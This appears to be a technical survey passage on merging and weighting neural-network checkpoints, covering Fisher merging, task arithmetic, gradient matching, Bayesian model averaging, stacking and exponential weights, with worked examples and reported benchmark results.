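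### Fisher merging

Suppose two checkpoints have different values for one parameter. A small change to that parameter would alter many of the first checkpoint's predictions but hardly any of the second's. A value halfway between them would harm the first checkpoint much more, so the merged value should be closer to the first checkpoint's value.

Fisher information measures this sensitivity. For one parameter of checkpoint k, it is

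F_k = mean over inputs x of E[(∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ)²]

where the expectation E is over the outputs y that the model itself would generate for x. At a peak of the likelihood, it corresponds to the curvature h of the average loss.

Matena and Raffel (2022), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, derive a merging rule from this quantity. They approximate each checkpoint's posterior by a Gaussian centered on its parameters, with F_k as the precision (the inverse of the variance). This is the Laplace approximation, and it assumes that training has reached a peak of the posterior. They then raise each Gaussian to a power λ_k, multiply them all, and look for the parameters at which the product is highest. For one parameter, the logarithm of the product is, apart from a constant,

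−½ Σ λ_k F_k (θ − θ_k)²

Its slope is zero where Σ λ_k F_k (θ − θ_k) = 0, which gives

θ* = Σ λ_k F_k θ_k / Σ λ_k F_k

The power λ_k is the same for every parameter in a checkpoint, while F_k varies by parameter. If every Gaussian has the same precision in every direction, F_k cancels and the rule becomes the ordinary weighted average Σ λ_k θ_k, provided the λ_k sum to 1. If the λ_k are also equal, the result is the plain mean.

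For example, suppose a parameter is 0 in one checkpoint and 1 in the other, with Fisher values of 9 and 1 and equal λ_k. The Fisher-weighted average is (9 × 0 + 1 × 1)/10 = 0.1, whereas the plain mean is 0.5. Under the quadratic approximation, the two checkpoints' losses rise by a total of 0.45 at 0.1 and 1.25 at 0.5.

The full Fisher matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, so Matena and Raffel keep only its diagonal. This ignores how parameters act together. In the toy network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, raising a and lowering b can leave the output unchanged, but a diagonal Fisher penalizes both changes. The rule also fails when F_k is close to zero in every checkpoint. In that case, they take the value from one chosen checkpoint, and which one they chose made little difference.

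Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in a parameter. For a classifier with one parameter θ that gives "yes" a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. An overconfident checkpoint can therefore have less influence on the merged model than a hesitant one, regardless of which is more accurate.

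F_k also doesn't reflect the size of the dataset, because it is a mean over examples, while the precision of a posterior grows in proportion to their number. If one checkpoint was trained on 100,000 examples and another on 1,000, the first would need a λ_k a hundred times larger to account for the difference.

### What the product of posteriors means

If two datasets D₁ and D₂ are independent given the parameters, Bayes' rule gives

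p(θ | D₁, D₂) ∝ p(θ | D₁) p(θ | D₂) / p(θ)

Each posterior on the right already contains the prior, so their product contains it twice, and dividing by the prior removes the extra copy. With K datasets, the division has to remove K − 1 extra copies.

In fine-tuning, the prior roughly pulls parameters toward their pretrained values. Suppose a parameter has a pretrained value of 0 and a prior precision of 2, and each of two datasets has a likelihood centered at 1 with a precision of 2. Fine-tuning on either dataset gives a value of 0.5 with a precision of 4. Multiplying the two posteriors leaves the parameter at 0.5, but training on both datasets would give (2 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 1)/6 = 0.67. The merged model stays too close to the pretrained one because multiplying the posteriors counts the prior twice.

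When checkpoints are trained on the same data, the product counts that data several times. If five runs each give a parameter a precision of 100, the product has a precision of 500, and the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.045 without any new data. This false certainty would matter to someone sampling models from the product, but it doesn't change the mean, because multiplying every precision by the same number leaves θ* unchanged. Choosing λ_k that sum to 1 avoids the overcounting.

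A more serious problem is that unequal Fisher values have no clear meaning for such checkpoints. On a single quadratic loss, the curvature is the same everywhere, so Fisher merging with equal λ_k gives the plain mean. Fisher values can differ because the loss is not quadratic or the estimates are noisy, but no checkpoint is based on more evidence than another. The Laplace approximation is also doubtful for checkpoints from the middle of a run, because they have not reached a peak of the posterior.

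Matena and Raffel nevertheless found a benefit from Fisher merging. They downloaded five fine-tuned versions of BERT-base for each of three text-classification datasets and merged each set of five with equal λ_k. On all three validation sets, Fisher merging was significantly more accurate than the plain mean and about as accurate as an ensemble of the five. But the plain mean is a weak baseline. When Wortsman and colleagues averaged all their BERT and T5 models for a task, the result almost always scored below the best single model. Matena and Raffel did not compare Fisher merging with the best of the five.

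Matena and Raffel also merged two versions of RoBERTa-large, a larger text model, both trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One version had additional training on a related dataset, and the merged model scored 2.2 points higher than that version, or about six more correct answers on a validation set of 277 examples. They chose the λ_k in such two-model merges by testing 50 settings on validation examples, so part of this gain may come from picking the best-scoring setting.

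"Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging" reports mixed results from merging RoBERTa models for three scientific text-classification datasets with a version pretrained further on text from the same field. Fisher merging scored 73.2 on one dataset and the plain average 72.5, with standard deviations of about 2 across five trials. On another, the plain average scored higher, 81.7 to 81.3.

### Task arithmetic and gradient mismatch

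Task arithmetic, the most successful method in the merges of unrelated language models, comes from Ilharco and colleagues (2022). With θ₀ for the pretrained parameters, its formula is

θ_TA = θ₀ + Σ α_k (θ_k − θ₀)

Task arithmetic differs from a weighted average when its coefficients α_k do not sum to 1. Developers can also make a coefficient negative to remove something the model has learned.

The product of posteriors shows how task arithmetic differs from averaging. If the prior and all K posteriors have the same precision, multiplying the posteriors gives the plain mean. Dividing out K − 1 copies of the prior then gives θ₀ + Σ (θ_k − θ₀), which is task arithmetic with every α_k equal to 1. But using the same precision throughout ignores the certainty that the data added to each posterior. In the example with a pretrained value of 0 and two fine-tuned values of 0.5, task arithmetic gives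 1.0, while joint training gives 0.67.

Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, derive an expression for this error. Their target is the model that training on all the datasets together would produce. If ℓ_k is the loss on dataset k and H₀ the precision of the prior, then for a single parameter

θ_joint − θ_TA = −(1/H₀) Σ α_k [ℓ′_k(θ_joint) − ℓ′_k(θ_k)]

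The term in brackets is the gradient mismatch, which is the change in the slope of a dataset's loss between that dataset's own fine-tuned model and the joint model. In the example, the slopes are −0.67 and −1, so each dataset contributes a mismatch of 0.33. Adding the two and dividing by H₀ = 2 gives 0.33, which is the amount by which task arithmetic overshoots.

Nobody can apply this correction directly, because it requires the joint model that merging is meant to replace. Daheim and colleagues therefore estimate the change in slope from the curvature H_k of each loss, which leads to

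θ̂ = θ₀ + Σ α_k × (H₀ + H_k)/(H₀ + Σ α_i H_i) × (θ_k − θ₀)

In the example, the fraction is 4/6 for both models, and the result is 0.67, as required. Setting every H_k to zero gives task arithmetic, which assumes that slopes do not change between the models. Setting H₀ to zero gives Fisher merging, which leaves out the shared starting point.

The practical gains over plain averaging were modest. Daheim and colleagues trained RoBERTa on film reviews, fine-tuned it separately on four more sets of reviews, and merged the results. Average accuracy over the five sets was:

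| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Joint training on all the data | 95.0 |
| Plain average | 94.1 |
| Fisher merging | 94.3 |
| Task arithmetic, α_k = 1 | 91.8 |
| Task arithmetic, α_k tuned on the test data | 94.4 |
| Gradient matching, α_k = 1 | 94.5 |

Gradient matching closed almost half of the gap between the plain average and joint training. Its clearest advantage was that it needed no tuning, while task arithmetic lost 2.6 points without tuning. Test error in this experiment rose with the measured gradient mismatch. With eight image-classification tasks, gradient matching was only slightly better than the best setting for task arithmetic, but it remained usable at larger values of α_k, where task arithmetic fell below the pretrained model.

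To reduce toxic output, Daheim and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change in its weights. Task arithmetic cut toxic responses from 15.4% to 13.1% but raised perplexity on ordinary text from 24.9 to 30.3. Gradient matching cut toxic responses to 12.8% and raised perplexity only to 26.9. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, neither method raised perplexity by more than 0.2.

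### Posterior correction

Gradient matching assumes that the penalty for leaving the pretrained parameters is quadratic. Khan (2025), in *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction*, gives an exact expression without this assumption. Each fine-tuned posterior stores the loss on its dataset as a simpler function, which is a straight line if the posterior is a Gaussian of fixed width and a parabola if the fine-tuning also estimates the width. Call this simpler function ℓ̂_k. The posterior from joint training is the distribution q that minimizes

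KL(q, merged posterior) + Σ α_k E_q[ℓ_k − ℓ̂_k] + a similar term for the pretraining loss

Here E_q is the average over models drawn from q. Simple merging leaves out the corrections, which are the differences between the true losses and their simpler versions. For task arithmetic, every ℓ̂_k is a straight line. In the example, each true loss is (θ − 1)², and its straight-line version at 0.5 has a slope of −1. The true loss flattens as θ approaches 1 but the line does not, so task arithmetic moves the parameter too far.

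Replacing each correction with a quadratic approximation gives the formula of Daheim and colleagues, and the slope of the correction is what they call gradient mismatch. Khan concludes that a merge can be improved by using posteriors that describe the losses better or by estimating the remaining error. Some federated-learning methods, which train one model on data held in several places, repeat the local training and merging until the corrections disappear. The repeated training takes more compute than merging finished checkpoints.

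### Better posteriors for multitask previews

A developer who wants one model for several tasks has to decide how much each task should count in training. Trying many mixtures takes a lot of compute. *Variational Model Merging for Pareto Front Estimation in Multitask Finetuning* (Monzón Maldonado, Daheim and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes one model per task, merges them with many values of α_k, and uses the merged models to preview what joint training would give.

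They compared three kinds of posterior. Gaussians with equal precision in every direction give ordinary weighted averaging. A full Gaussian would use the whole curvature matrix, but in practice they often used only its diagonal, much as in Fisher merging. The third kind is a mixture of several Gaussians per task, each centered on a different checkpoint. A mixture has no simple formula for its peak, so the procedure starts from a provisional merged model. It calculates the share of the density there that comes from each checkpoint's Gaussian, multiplies that checkpoint's curvature by this share, and merges again, repeating these steps five to ten times.

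The table gives the best score each method reached with any task mixture. Scores are accuracy in percent, except for translation, which is scored in BLEU.

| Model and tasks | Equal precision | Curvature | Mixture | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, three groups of CIFAR-10 classes | 63.2 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 68.1 |
| ViT-B/32, satellite images, cars and scenes | 79.2 | 80.0 | 80.5 | 84.4 |
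| ViT-B/32, road signs, aerial images and house numbers | 86.0 | 88.3 | 88.1 | 97.3 |
| RoBERTa, three sets of reviews | 93.5 | 93.6 | 94.1 | 95.5 |
| Gemma-2B, German and French to English | 25.9 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 26.7 |

Weighting by curvature alone made almost no difference for the two language models. Mixtures did a little better, but that may be partly because they pooled several checkpoints per task. None of the merged models performed as well as joint training.

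A merged model used to preview joint training only has to identify a good task mixture, and plain averaging did that about as well as the other two merging methods. Monzón Maldonado and colleagues took the five mixtures that scored best under each method and used them for joint training. On road signs, aerial images and house numbers, the best resulting accuracy was 97.1% with plain averaging and 97.2% with each of the other methods. For translation, the three scores were 26.7, 26.7 and 26.6.

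Monzón Maldonado and colleagues also argue that a more flexible family of posteriors can never make a merge worse. They measure the quality of a merge by its KL divergence from the joint posterior, but a lower divergence does not necessarily mean higher accuracy. They also assume that an approximation that describes each loss better near its own fine-tuned model will describe it better near the joint model too. That is plausible when the models are close together, but a parabola that fits well at one point can fit badly further away.

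Merging saved a lot of time. Joint training of Gemma-2B took about 17 hours for a single task mixture, while separate fine-tuning took eight to nine hours per task and each merge then took about a minute. Mixtures can require 3 to 30 training runs per task, although a version that uses less compute takes several checkpoints from each run.

### Heavy-tailed experts

A Gaussian penalty grows with the square of the distance, so a checkpoint far from the others has a strong effect on the merged model. Bui, Van and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging as Probabilistic Inference in Fine-Tuning Parameter Space*, propose a penalty that limits this effect. Let u_k be checkpoint k's change from the pretrained parameters and u the merged change. The penalty for checkpoint k depends on the residual

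r_k = (u − u_k) · u_k

This residual measures how far the merged model has moved from checkpoint k along the direction in which fine-tuning moved that checkpoint. Merging seven fine-tuned image models with existing methods produced large residuals much more often than a Gaussian distribution would predict. A Cauchy distribution, which gives extreme values more probability, fitted better.

They therefore give each checkpoint the Cauchy penalty log(1 + r_k²/γ²), where r_k is the checkpoint's residual and γ sets the scale. With γ = 1, the slope of this penalty is 1 at a residual of 1 and only 0.2 at a residual of 10, while a Gaussian penalty of ½r_k² has slopes of 1 and 10 at the same points. Because the Cauchy penalty has no closed-form minimum, the algorithm gives each checkpoint a weight of roughly 1/(r_k² + γ²), solves for the merged change, recalculates the residuals and repeats. In tests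 on one image model, the result settled within a few rounds.

Merging seven versions of ViT-B/32, each fine-tuned on a different image dataset, gave these average accuracies:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuned models | 95.0 |
| Plain average | 64.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 67.9 |
| Fisher merging | 72.1 |
| DOGE-TA, which aligns the changes before merging | 83.0 |
| Cauchy experts | 84.2 |

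Fisher merging beat the plain average by 8 points here, but by only 0.2 points in Daheim and colleagues' experiment. These seven datasets include handwritten digits, cars, textures and satellite images, whereas Daheim and colleagues used only reviews. *Dynamic Fisher-weighted Model Merging via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) likewise describes simple averaging as a strong baseline for a single task but well short of what is needed for multitask merging.

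On eight language tasks with Flan-T5-base, Cauchy experts averaged 81.9%, compared with 78.2% for the plain average and 79.9% for DOGE-TA. Two of the eight tasks account for most of the gain over the plain average. Bui and colleagues also merged three older models built on Llama-2-7B: a chatbot, a coding model and a mathematics model. On the GSM8K word problems, the Cauchy merge scored 62%, compared with 58% for the mathematics model, 46% for task arithmetic and 40% for the plain average. The test covered only mathematics, so it does not show whether the merged model kept the other two models' abilities.

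These comparisons do not show how much the heavy tails contribute, because the method also restricts its penalty to movement along each checkpoint's own direction. Suppose two checkpoints' changes are perpendicular and each has length 1. Averaging the changes leaves a residual of −0.5 for each checkpoint, while adding them leaves none. The penalty is therefore lower for the sum than for the average, whatever the shape of its tails. A fairer test would compare Cauchy and Gaussian penalties on the same residuals.

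### The cost of estimating curvature

The Cauchy method needs no gradients, and merging the three 7-billion-parameter models took 122 seconds on two graphics processors. Fisher merging requires gradients from training data, and estimating them takes up nearly all of its computation. Matena and Raffel calculated that merging and evaluating one BERT-base model took a sixth of the computation needed to fine-tune it for ten passes over a small dataset, while plain averaging took 1/275 of that computation. Fisher merging may not need the full training set. In one of their tests, accuracy was 73.4% with Fisher values from the full set and 72.7% with values from 256 examples, which was still higher than with plain averaging.

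Calculating Fisher values can take much longer than expected from the number of operations. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) needed about eight hours to calculate them for a merge of eight T5-Large models. The calculation squares each example's gradient separately, but training software normally computes one gradient for a whole batch, so developers often process the examples one at a time. They also need the training data, which a model's publishers may not have released. Li and colleagues suspect that such obstacles explain why mergekit, a popular merging library, did not offer Fisher merging.

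They reuse the moving average of each parameter's squared gradient that the Adam optimizer already keeps. Loading it took less than 0.1 seconds. This average differs slightly from the Fisher estimate because Adam averages the gradients in a batch before squaring them. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, the mean of their squares is 1, which is what the Fisher estimate uses, but Adam squares their mean and gets 0. Adam's average also includes gradients from earlier in the run, when the parameters were different.

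Despite these differences, the substitute worked at least as well as true Fisher values in both of Li and colleagues' merging experiments. With the T5 models, it did considerably better, which they attribute to the instability of multitask merging, and both methods were far better than plain averaging. With RoBERTa and gradient matching, the two performed similarly and only slightly better than plain averaging. The substitute could do worse when the models had not finished training, which is a drawback for checkpoints from early in a run. Developers rarely publish the optimizer's data, so the method mainly suits teams merging their own models, who have to save an extra number for every parameter of each checkpoint.

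## What weights does Bayes' rule give to a set of checkpoints?

Bayes' rule usually gives almost all the weight to the checkpoint that fits the data best, even if the others fit nearly as well. Each weight is the probability that a particular checkpoint generated the data, and with a large dataset this probability is usually close to 1 for one checkpoint. The weights don't measure how useful each checkpoint would be in a mixture. Stacking and exponential weighting are better suited to building mixtures, but their guarantees apply to combining the checkpoints' predictions, not to averaging their parameters.

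### Bayesian model averaging

Statisticians often select one model and then proceed as if it had generated the data. Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues (1999), in *Bayesian model averaging*, argue that this leads to overconfident conclusions. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) keeps all the models and mixes their predictions:

p(y | D) = Σ p(k | D) p(y | k, D), with p(k | D) ∝ p(k) p(D | k)

Here p(k) is the prior probability of model k. The other factor, p(D | k), is its marginal likelihood:

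p(D | k) = ∫ p(D | θ, k) p(θ | k) dθ

The marginal likelihood averages the likelihood over every parameter setting, weighted by the prior, so it can be low even if the model's best setting fits the data very well.

The weights depend heavily on the prior for the parameters. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a parameter whose estimate is likely to be between −1 and 1. Normal priors with scales of 10 and 1,000 are both almost flat over that range. Switching from the first to the second hardly affects the model's predictions but divides the model's posterior probability by about 100. With ten such parameters, the factor would be 100^10. Hoeting and colleagues recommend a prior that is fairly flat where the likelihood is substantial and not much wider than that, but such a prior is hard to arrange for a network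 with billions of parameters.

*Revisiting Bayesian Model Averaging in the Era of Foundation Models* (Park, 2025) avoids most of the integral by freezing the pretrained networks and treating only a linear classifier on top of each as uncertain. It then averages the classifiers' predictions, weighted by posterior probability. On images, this beat an equally weighted average and roughly matched a soup of fine-tuned CLIP models. Park warns that posteriors calculated from training data may be unreliable when the new data are very different.

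BMA's gains can be modest even in conventional statistics. In one example, Hoeting and colleagues used BMA to sort patients with liver disease into risk groups. Of the patients it classed as high-risk, 81% died, compared with 75% for a standard method of choosing variables and 72% for the single most probable model. In a comment published with the paper, David Draper calculated standard errors of 5 to 6 percentage points for these figures, so the differences could be due to chance.

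### From marginal likelihood to perplexity

A checkpoint is a single parameter setting, so there is nothing to integrate over. Practical rules use the checkpoint's likelihood on held-out data, because likelihood on the training data would reward memorization.

A checkpoint's held-out score differs from the marginal likelihood of the model being trained. By the chain rule of probability, the marginal likelihood is the product of the probabilities that the model gives each observation after learning only from the earlier ones. It therefore includes the poor predictions the model makes before it has seen much data, while a held-out score measures only the finished checkpoint. Yao and colleagues call weights pseudo-BMA when leave-one-out predictions, each made by a model fitted to all the other observations, replace the marginal likelihood. Scoring fixed checkpoints on held-out text follows the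 same idea.

Suppose the held-out text has N tokens and checkpoint k has an average loss of ℓ_k per token. Its perplexity is PPL_k = exp(ℓ_k), so its likelihood is

p(D | θ_k) = exp(−Nℓ_k) = PPL_k^(−N)

With equal priors, the posterior weights are

w_k = PPL_k^(−N) / Σ_j PPL_j^(−N)

Suppose three checkpoints have perplexities of 4.00, 4.02 and 4.10 on 100,000 tokens. The first two differ in average loss by only 0.005, but the difference adds up to 499 over all the tokens. The first checkpoint is therefore e^499 times as probable as the second, a factor of more than 10^216, so the mixture is effectively the first checkpoint alone.

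Tempering makes the weights more even by replacing N with a smaller number τ, which is the same as raising the likelihood to the power τ/N:

| Exponent | PPL 4.00 | PPL 4.02 | PPL 4.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (Bayes' rule) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 0 (equal weights) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A difference in loss of 1/τ changes the relative weight of two checkpoints by a factor of e, or about 2.7. At τ = 100, that difference is 0.01. Bayes' rule doesn't determine τ, so the developer has to choose it, for instance by testing several values on validation data. Once τ is fixed, more held-out text makes the losses more precise without making the weights more extreme.

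One reason to soften the weights is that the scores are noisy. Suppose the difference in loss between the first two checkpoints varies independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure). Over 1,000 tokens, the better checkpoint's total loss is 5 lower, with a standard error of 9.5. That gap could easily be due to chance, yet the formula gives the better checkpoint 99% of the weight.

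Yao and colleagues correct for such noise with the Bayesian bootstrap, which repeatedly gives the observations random weights, recalculates the model weights each time, and averages the results. In this example, the better checkpoint would get about 70% of the weight. With 100,000 tokens, however, its lead would be 499 with a standard error of 95, and it would again get almost all the weight. The bootstrap accounts for uncertainty about the scores, but it still favors only the best single checkpoint.

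### Minka's objection

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, explains that this concentration follows from BMA's assumption that exactly one model generated all the data, and is not a fault in the calculation. The weights represent uncertainty about which model that was, and this uncertainty disappears as data accumulate. Minka therefore calls BMA "soft model selection".

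He illustrates this with three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle also represents the hypothesis that the points inside it are the "o" points. All three hypotheses are wrong, but an equal vote among them classifies every point correctly. As the data grow, BMA shifts its weight to the circle that fits slightly better than the others, and BMA becomes less accurate.

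Minka notes that the same thing would happen with error rates of 20% and 19.99%. If each hypothesis gives its preferred label a probability of 0.8, every extra mistake divides its likelihood by 4. After a million examples, the worse hypothesis has made about 100 more mistakes, which makes it 4^100, or about 10^60, times less probable.

Yao and colleagues use the term "M-open" for problems in which the true source of the data is not among the candidates and nobody can write it down. Instruction tuning is such a problem, because no checkpoint generated the responses that people wrote. As data accumulate, BMA moves all its weight to the candidate with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, even if a mixture would be closer.

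BMA has a guarantee that seems to contradict this. In the version Park gives, if new data follow the mixture's own predictions, the mixture's expected log loss is no higher than that of any single model. Because of that assumption, the guarantee does not cover the case where all the candidates are wrong.

Minka's remedy is to apply Bayes' rule to weighted combinations of models rather than to individual models, so that each hypothesis is that a particular combination generated the data. *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, by Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, takes up this approach.

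### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that make the mixture itself predict well. In Yao and colleagues' version, they maximize

(1/n) Σ_i log Σ_k w_k p_k(y_i), with every w_k ≥ 0 and Σ w_k = 1

where p_k(y_i) is the probability that model k gives observation i without having been fitted to it. The sum over models is inside the logarithm, so a model earns weight by doing well where the others do badly.

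In an invented example, checkpoint A gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on 500 questions and 0.2 on another 500. Checkpoint B gives it 0.2 on the first 500 and 0.8 on the others. A is more probable than B by a factor of (0.9/0.8)^500, or more than 10^25, so BMA uses A alone, for an average loss of 0.86. Stacking gives A a weight of 0.52 and B a weight of 0.48, which lowers the loss to 0.65. With equal weights, the loss would be only 0.0004 higher than with stacking.

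Yao and colleagues show the same contrast with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidates are normal distributions with the same variance and whole-number means from 1 to 8. BMA converges on the candidate with mean 3, whose long-run loss is 0.08 above that of the true distribution. A mixture with about 62% on mean 3 and 38% on mean 4 reduces the excess to about 0.01. In their simulations, stacking scored better than BMA except with extremely small samples.

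They also compared the methods on 15 regression models. When each model contained only one of the 15 relevant variables, stacking did best overall. When one of the models was correct, most methods identified it given enough data, but BMA did not, because of the priors on the parameters. Stacking was unstable with very small samples because it estimates all the weights from few observations.

### Putting a prior on the weights

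Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior*, make stacking more stable with a prior. They assign a probability to every possible set of weights w = (w₁, …, w_K):

p(w | D) ∝ p(w) exp(−ηn × average loss of the mixture with weights w)

This is a Gibbs posterior, which resembles an ordinary posterior but can use any measure of loss. η controls how much weight the data get relative to the prior. With log loss and η = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule applied to mixtures of fixed models, much as Minka suggested. Wadsworth and Niemi instead use a loss that compares the whole predicted distribution with the observed value, and they take the posterior mean as their weights. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the best mixture, whereas BMA concentrates on the best single model.

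In one simulation, the data came from a distribution with two peaks, and none of the six candidates had more than one. With ten observations, BMA already gave nearly all the weight to one candidate. The Gibbs posterior spread its weights and matched the true distribution better as the sample grew.

However, equal weighting beats more sophisticated schemes so often that forecasters call this the "forecast combination puzzle". The example of checkpoints A and B suggests one reason. The loss changes very little near the best weights, so errors in estimating them can easily raise the loss by more than the best weights would lower it relative to equal weighting.

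Wadsworth and Niemi tested a prior that favors equal weights. They combined four forecasts of the number of infections in 3,000 simulated disease outbreaks. A weak prior let each weight vary around 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.19, and a strong prior reduced this to 0.03. In most weeks the strong prior had a better average score than the weak prior, Bayesian model averaging or exactly equal weights. It did not have the best median score, and its forecasts were less well calibrated than the weak prior's. They conclude that pulling the weights towards equality protects against occasional very bad forecasts.

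### Exponential weights

Both BMA and tempering are forms of exponential weighting, in which each model's weight falls exponentially with its total loss:

w_k ∝ exp(−total loss of model k / T)

T is called the temperature. With log loss and equal priors, T = 1 gives Bayes' rule. Tempering with τ = 100 on 100,000 tokens corresponds to T = 1,000.

At T = 1, the mixture's total loss is at most log K higher than the best checkpoint's, because the mixture's probability for the data is the mean of the K checkpoints' probabilities and so is at least 1/K of the best one's. For three checkpoints, that is 1.1 over the whole text, regardless of the text's length or source. The bound applies to a mixture whose weights follow Bayes' rule after every token. It compares the mixture only with the best single checkpoint, so it is consistent with Minka's point that a better combination may exist.

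Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation*, prove a related result for weights that stay fixed after n observations. For M models, the expected loss of the mixture on new data is at most

loss of the best model + T log M / (n + 1)

The loss must be bounded, must not change too abruptly with the prediction, and must curve upward everywhere. For squared loss on outcomes between 0 and 1, the bound holds at any temperature of at least 4. With ten models, 999 observations and a temperature of 4, the excess is at most 0.009. No method can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Lecué and Mendelson posed the question in 2013.

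The proof compares the weights with and without a given observation. Suppose two models have equal weights when the observation is included, they predict 0.2 and 0.8, and the outcome is 1. Their squared losses are 0.64 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.34. Leaving the observation out raises the weight of the model that predicted it badly. At T = 4, that weight rises only from 0.50 to 0.54, and the mixture's loss is 0.27, below the mean. At T = 0.1, the weight rises to almost 1, and the mixture's loss is 0.64. Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that at T = 4 or above the mixture's loss never exceeds the mean in this comparison.

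Very low temperatures are suboptimal because they amount to picking the best-scoring model. Temperatures that grow with n are also suboptimal, because the weights stay too even. Keeping τ fixed makes T grow with n, so the theorem does not support tempering with a fixed τ. But the negative result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out a fixed τ for a particular set of checkpoints. The guarantee is also an average over possible datasets, and at any temperature the method can fall short of the optimal rate with non-negligible probability. The theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, because their log loss has no upper limit.

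### From mixed predictions to mixed parameters

The guarantees for BMA, stacking and exponential weights all apply to mixing predictions, not parameters. The proof by Høgsgaard and colleagues relies on a mixture of two predictions having a lower loss than the mean of their losses. Averaging parameters has the same effect only if the loss is also convex between the checkpoints, so a loss barrier there would invalidate the proof for averaged parameters.

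If the loss is convex across the whole region between the checkpoints, then

L(Σ w_k θ_k) ≤ Σ w_k L(θ_k)

For the three checkpoints with perplexities of 4.00, 4.02 and 4.10, the averaged model's perplexity on the same text would then be at most 4.01 with τ = 100 and at most 4.04 with equal coefficients. Even equal averaging would therefore raise perplexity by at most 0.04 over the best checkpoint. The bound doesn't guarantee any improvement, though, and it doesn't apply to other text.

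A small spread between the checkpoints also helps, because averaging their parameters is then nearly equivalent to averaging their outputs. The averaged model and the ensemble therefore have similar losses. But the averaged model may not keep the ensemble's advantage over its members, because that advantage and the approximation error both shrink with the square of the spread.

Averaging parameters can also do better than any mixture of predictions. In Yao and colleagues' example, averaging the means 3 and 4 with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4 gives a mean of 3.4, which reproduces the true distribution exactly. No mixture of the eight candidates can do this, a limitation that Yoo (2018) also raises in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*. Averaging does worse on Wadsworth and Niemi's two-peaked distribution, where averaging the means of the peaks would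 give a single peak between them, where there are few data. Weights that work well for mixing predictions may therefore work badly for averaging parameters. The learned soup of Wortsman and colleagues avoids this problem by choosing coefficients that minimize the loss of the averaged model.

### A prior for checkpoints from one run

With 100,000 tokens, the prior hardly matters, because no reasonable prior could offset a factor of 10^216. Tempering makes the prior matter a great deal. At τ = 10, the checkpoint with a perplexity of 4.00 gets only 1.28 times the weight of the one with 4.10, so a prior that favored the second by two to one would give the second more weight.

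An equal prior makes the result depend on how often the developer saved the model. Saving twice as often near the end of a run doubles the prior probability of that part of the run. Yao and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding copies of the candidate with mean 4 to their list. With 15 observations, the candidate with mean 3 is typically about 4.5 times as probable as the one with mean 4, so five copies of the mean-4 candidate outweigh it. BMA got worse as they added copies, while stacking did not change apart from numerical noise.

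*Dilution Priors* (George, 2010) proposes priors that spread probability over groups of similar models instead of over individual models. One version, which George credits to J. M. Steele, makes each model's prior proportional to the sum of its distances from all the others. Three equally distant models get a third each. If two of them become identical, those two get a quarter each and the other gets half.

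For checkpoints, this rule would give half the prior to each of two runs, even if one run had nine nearly identical checkpoints and the other had one. Adding a third run with one checkpoint would make the correction for near-duplicates incomplete. If the three runs were equally far apart, the run with nine checkpoints would get 47% of the prior and the others 26% each. George mentions distances between the models' predicted distributions, which make more sense for networks than distances between parameters, since networks with different parameters can compute the same function.

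Within a single run, however, the distance rule's preference for isolated checkpoints can put too much weight on early ones, which are usually worse. Early checkpoints are often far apart because the model is still improving quickly, while late ones lie close together. A developer who expects later checkpoints to be better could use a prior that rises with the training step, as an exponential moving average does in effect.

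If the checkpoints are draws from the posterior and the developer saves them at regular intervals, equal weights are already correct and neither correction is appropriate. A cluster of checkpoints is evidence that its region of parameter space is probable, and diluting the cluster's weight would discard that evidence. A dilution prior suits a list of models someone has assembled arbitrarily. Checkpoints from a short fine-tuning run fit neither description well, because they are not independent hypotheses and the run is rarely long enough to sample the posterior.

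## Does weighting checkpoints by their scores beat equal weighting?

Weighting checkpoints by their scores has rarely beaten equal weighting by a clear margin, except when the pool contains bad checkpoints. Using labelled examples to search for the weights has given larger gains, but that evidence comes mostly from image models and from pretraining checkpoints that were still improving. The one study here that weights instruction-tuned checkpoints by their loss measured only a validation loss, and its gains on other tasks are about as large as its measurement noise.

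### What unequal weights cost

An unequal average removes less noise than an equal one. If the checkpoints' errors all have variance σ² and correlation ρ, the error of their weighted average has variance

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ) Σ w_k²]

This is the formula for equal averaging with Σ w_k² in place of 1/K. A weighted average therefore removes as much noise as an equal average of

K_eff = 1 / Σ w_k²

checkpoints. This quantity is the effective number of checkpoints. It is K when all the weights are equal and 1 when one checkpoint has all the weight. For the three checkpoints with perplexities of 4.00, 4.02 and 4.10, tempered posterior weights give an effective number of 2.97 at τ = 10, 2.08 at τ = 100 and 1.01 at τ = 1,000.

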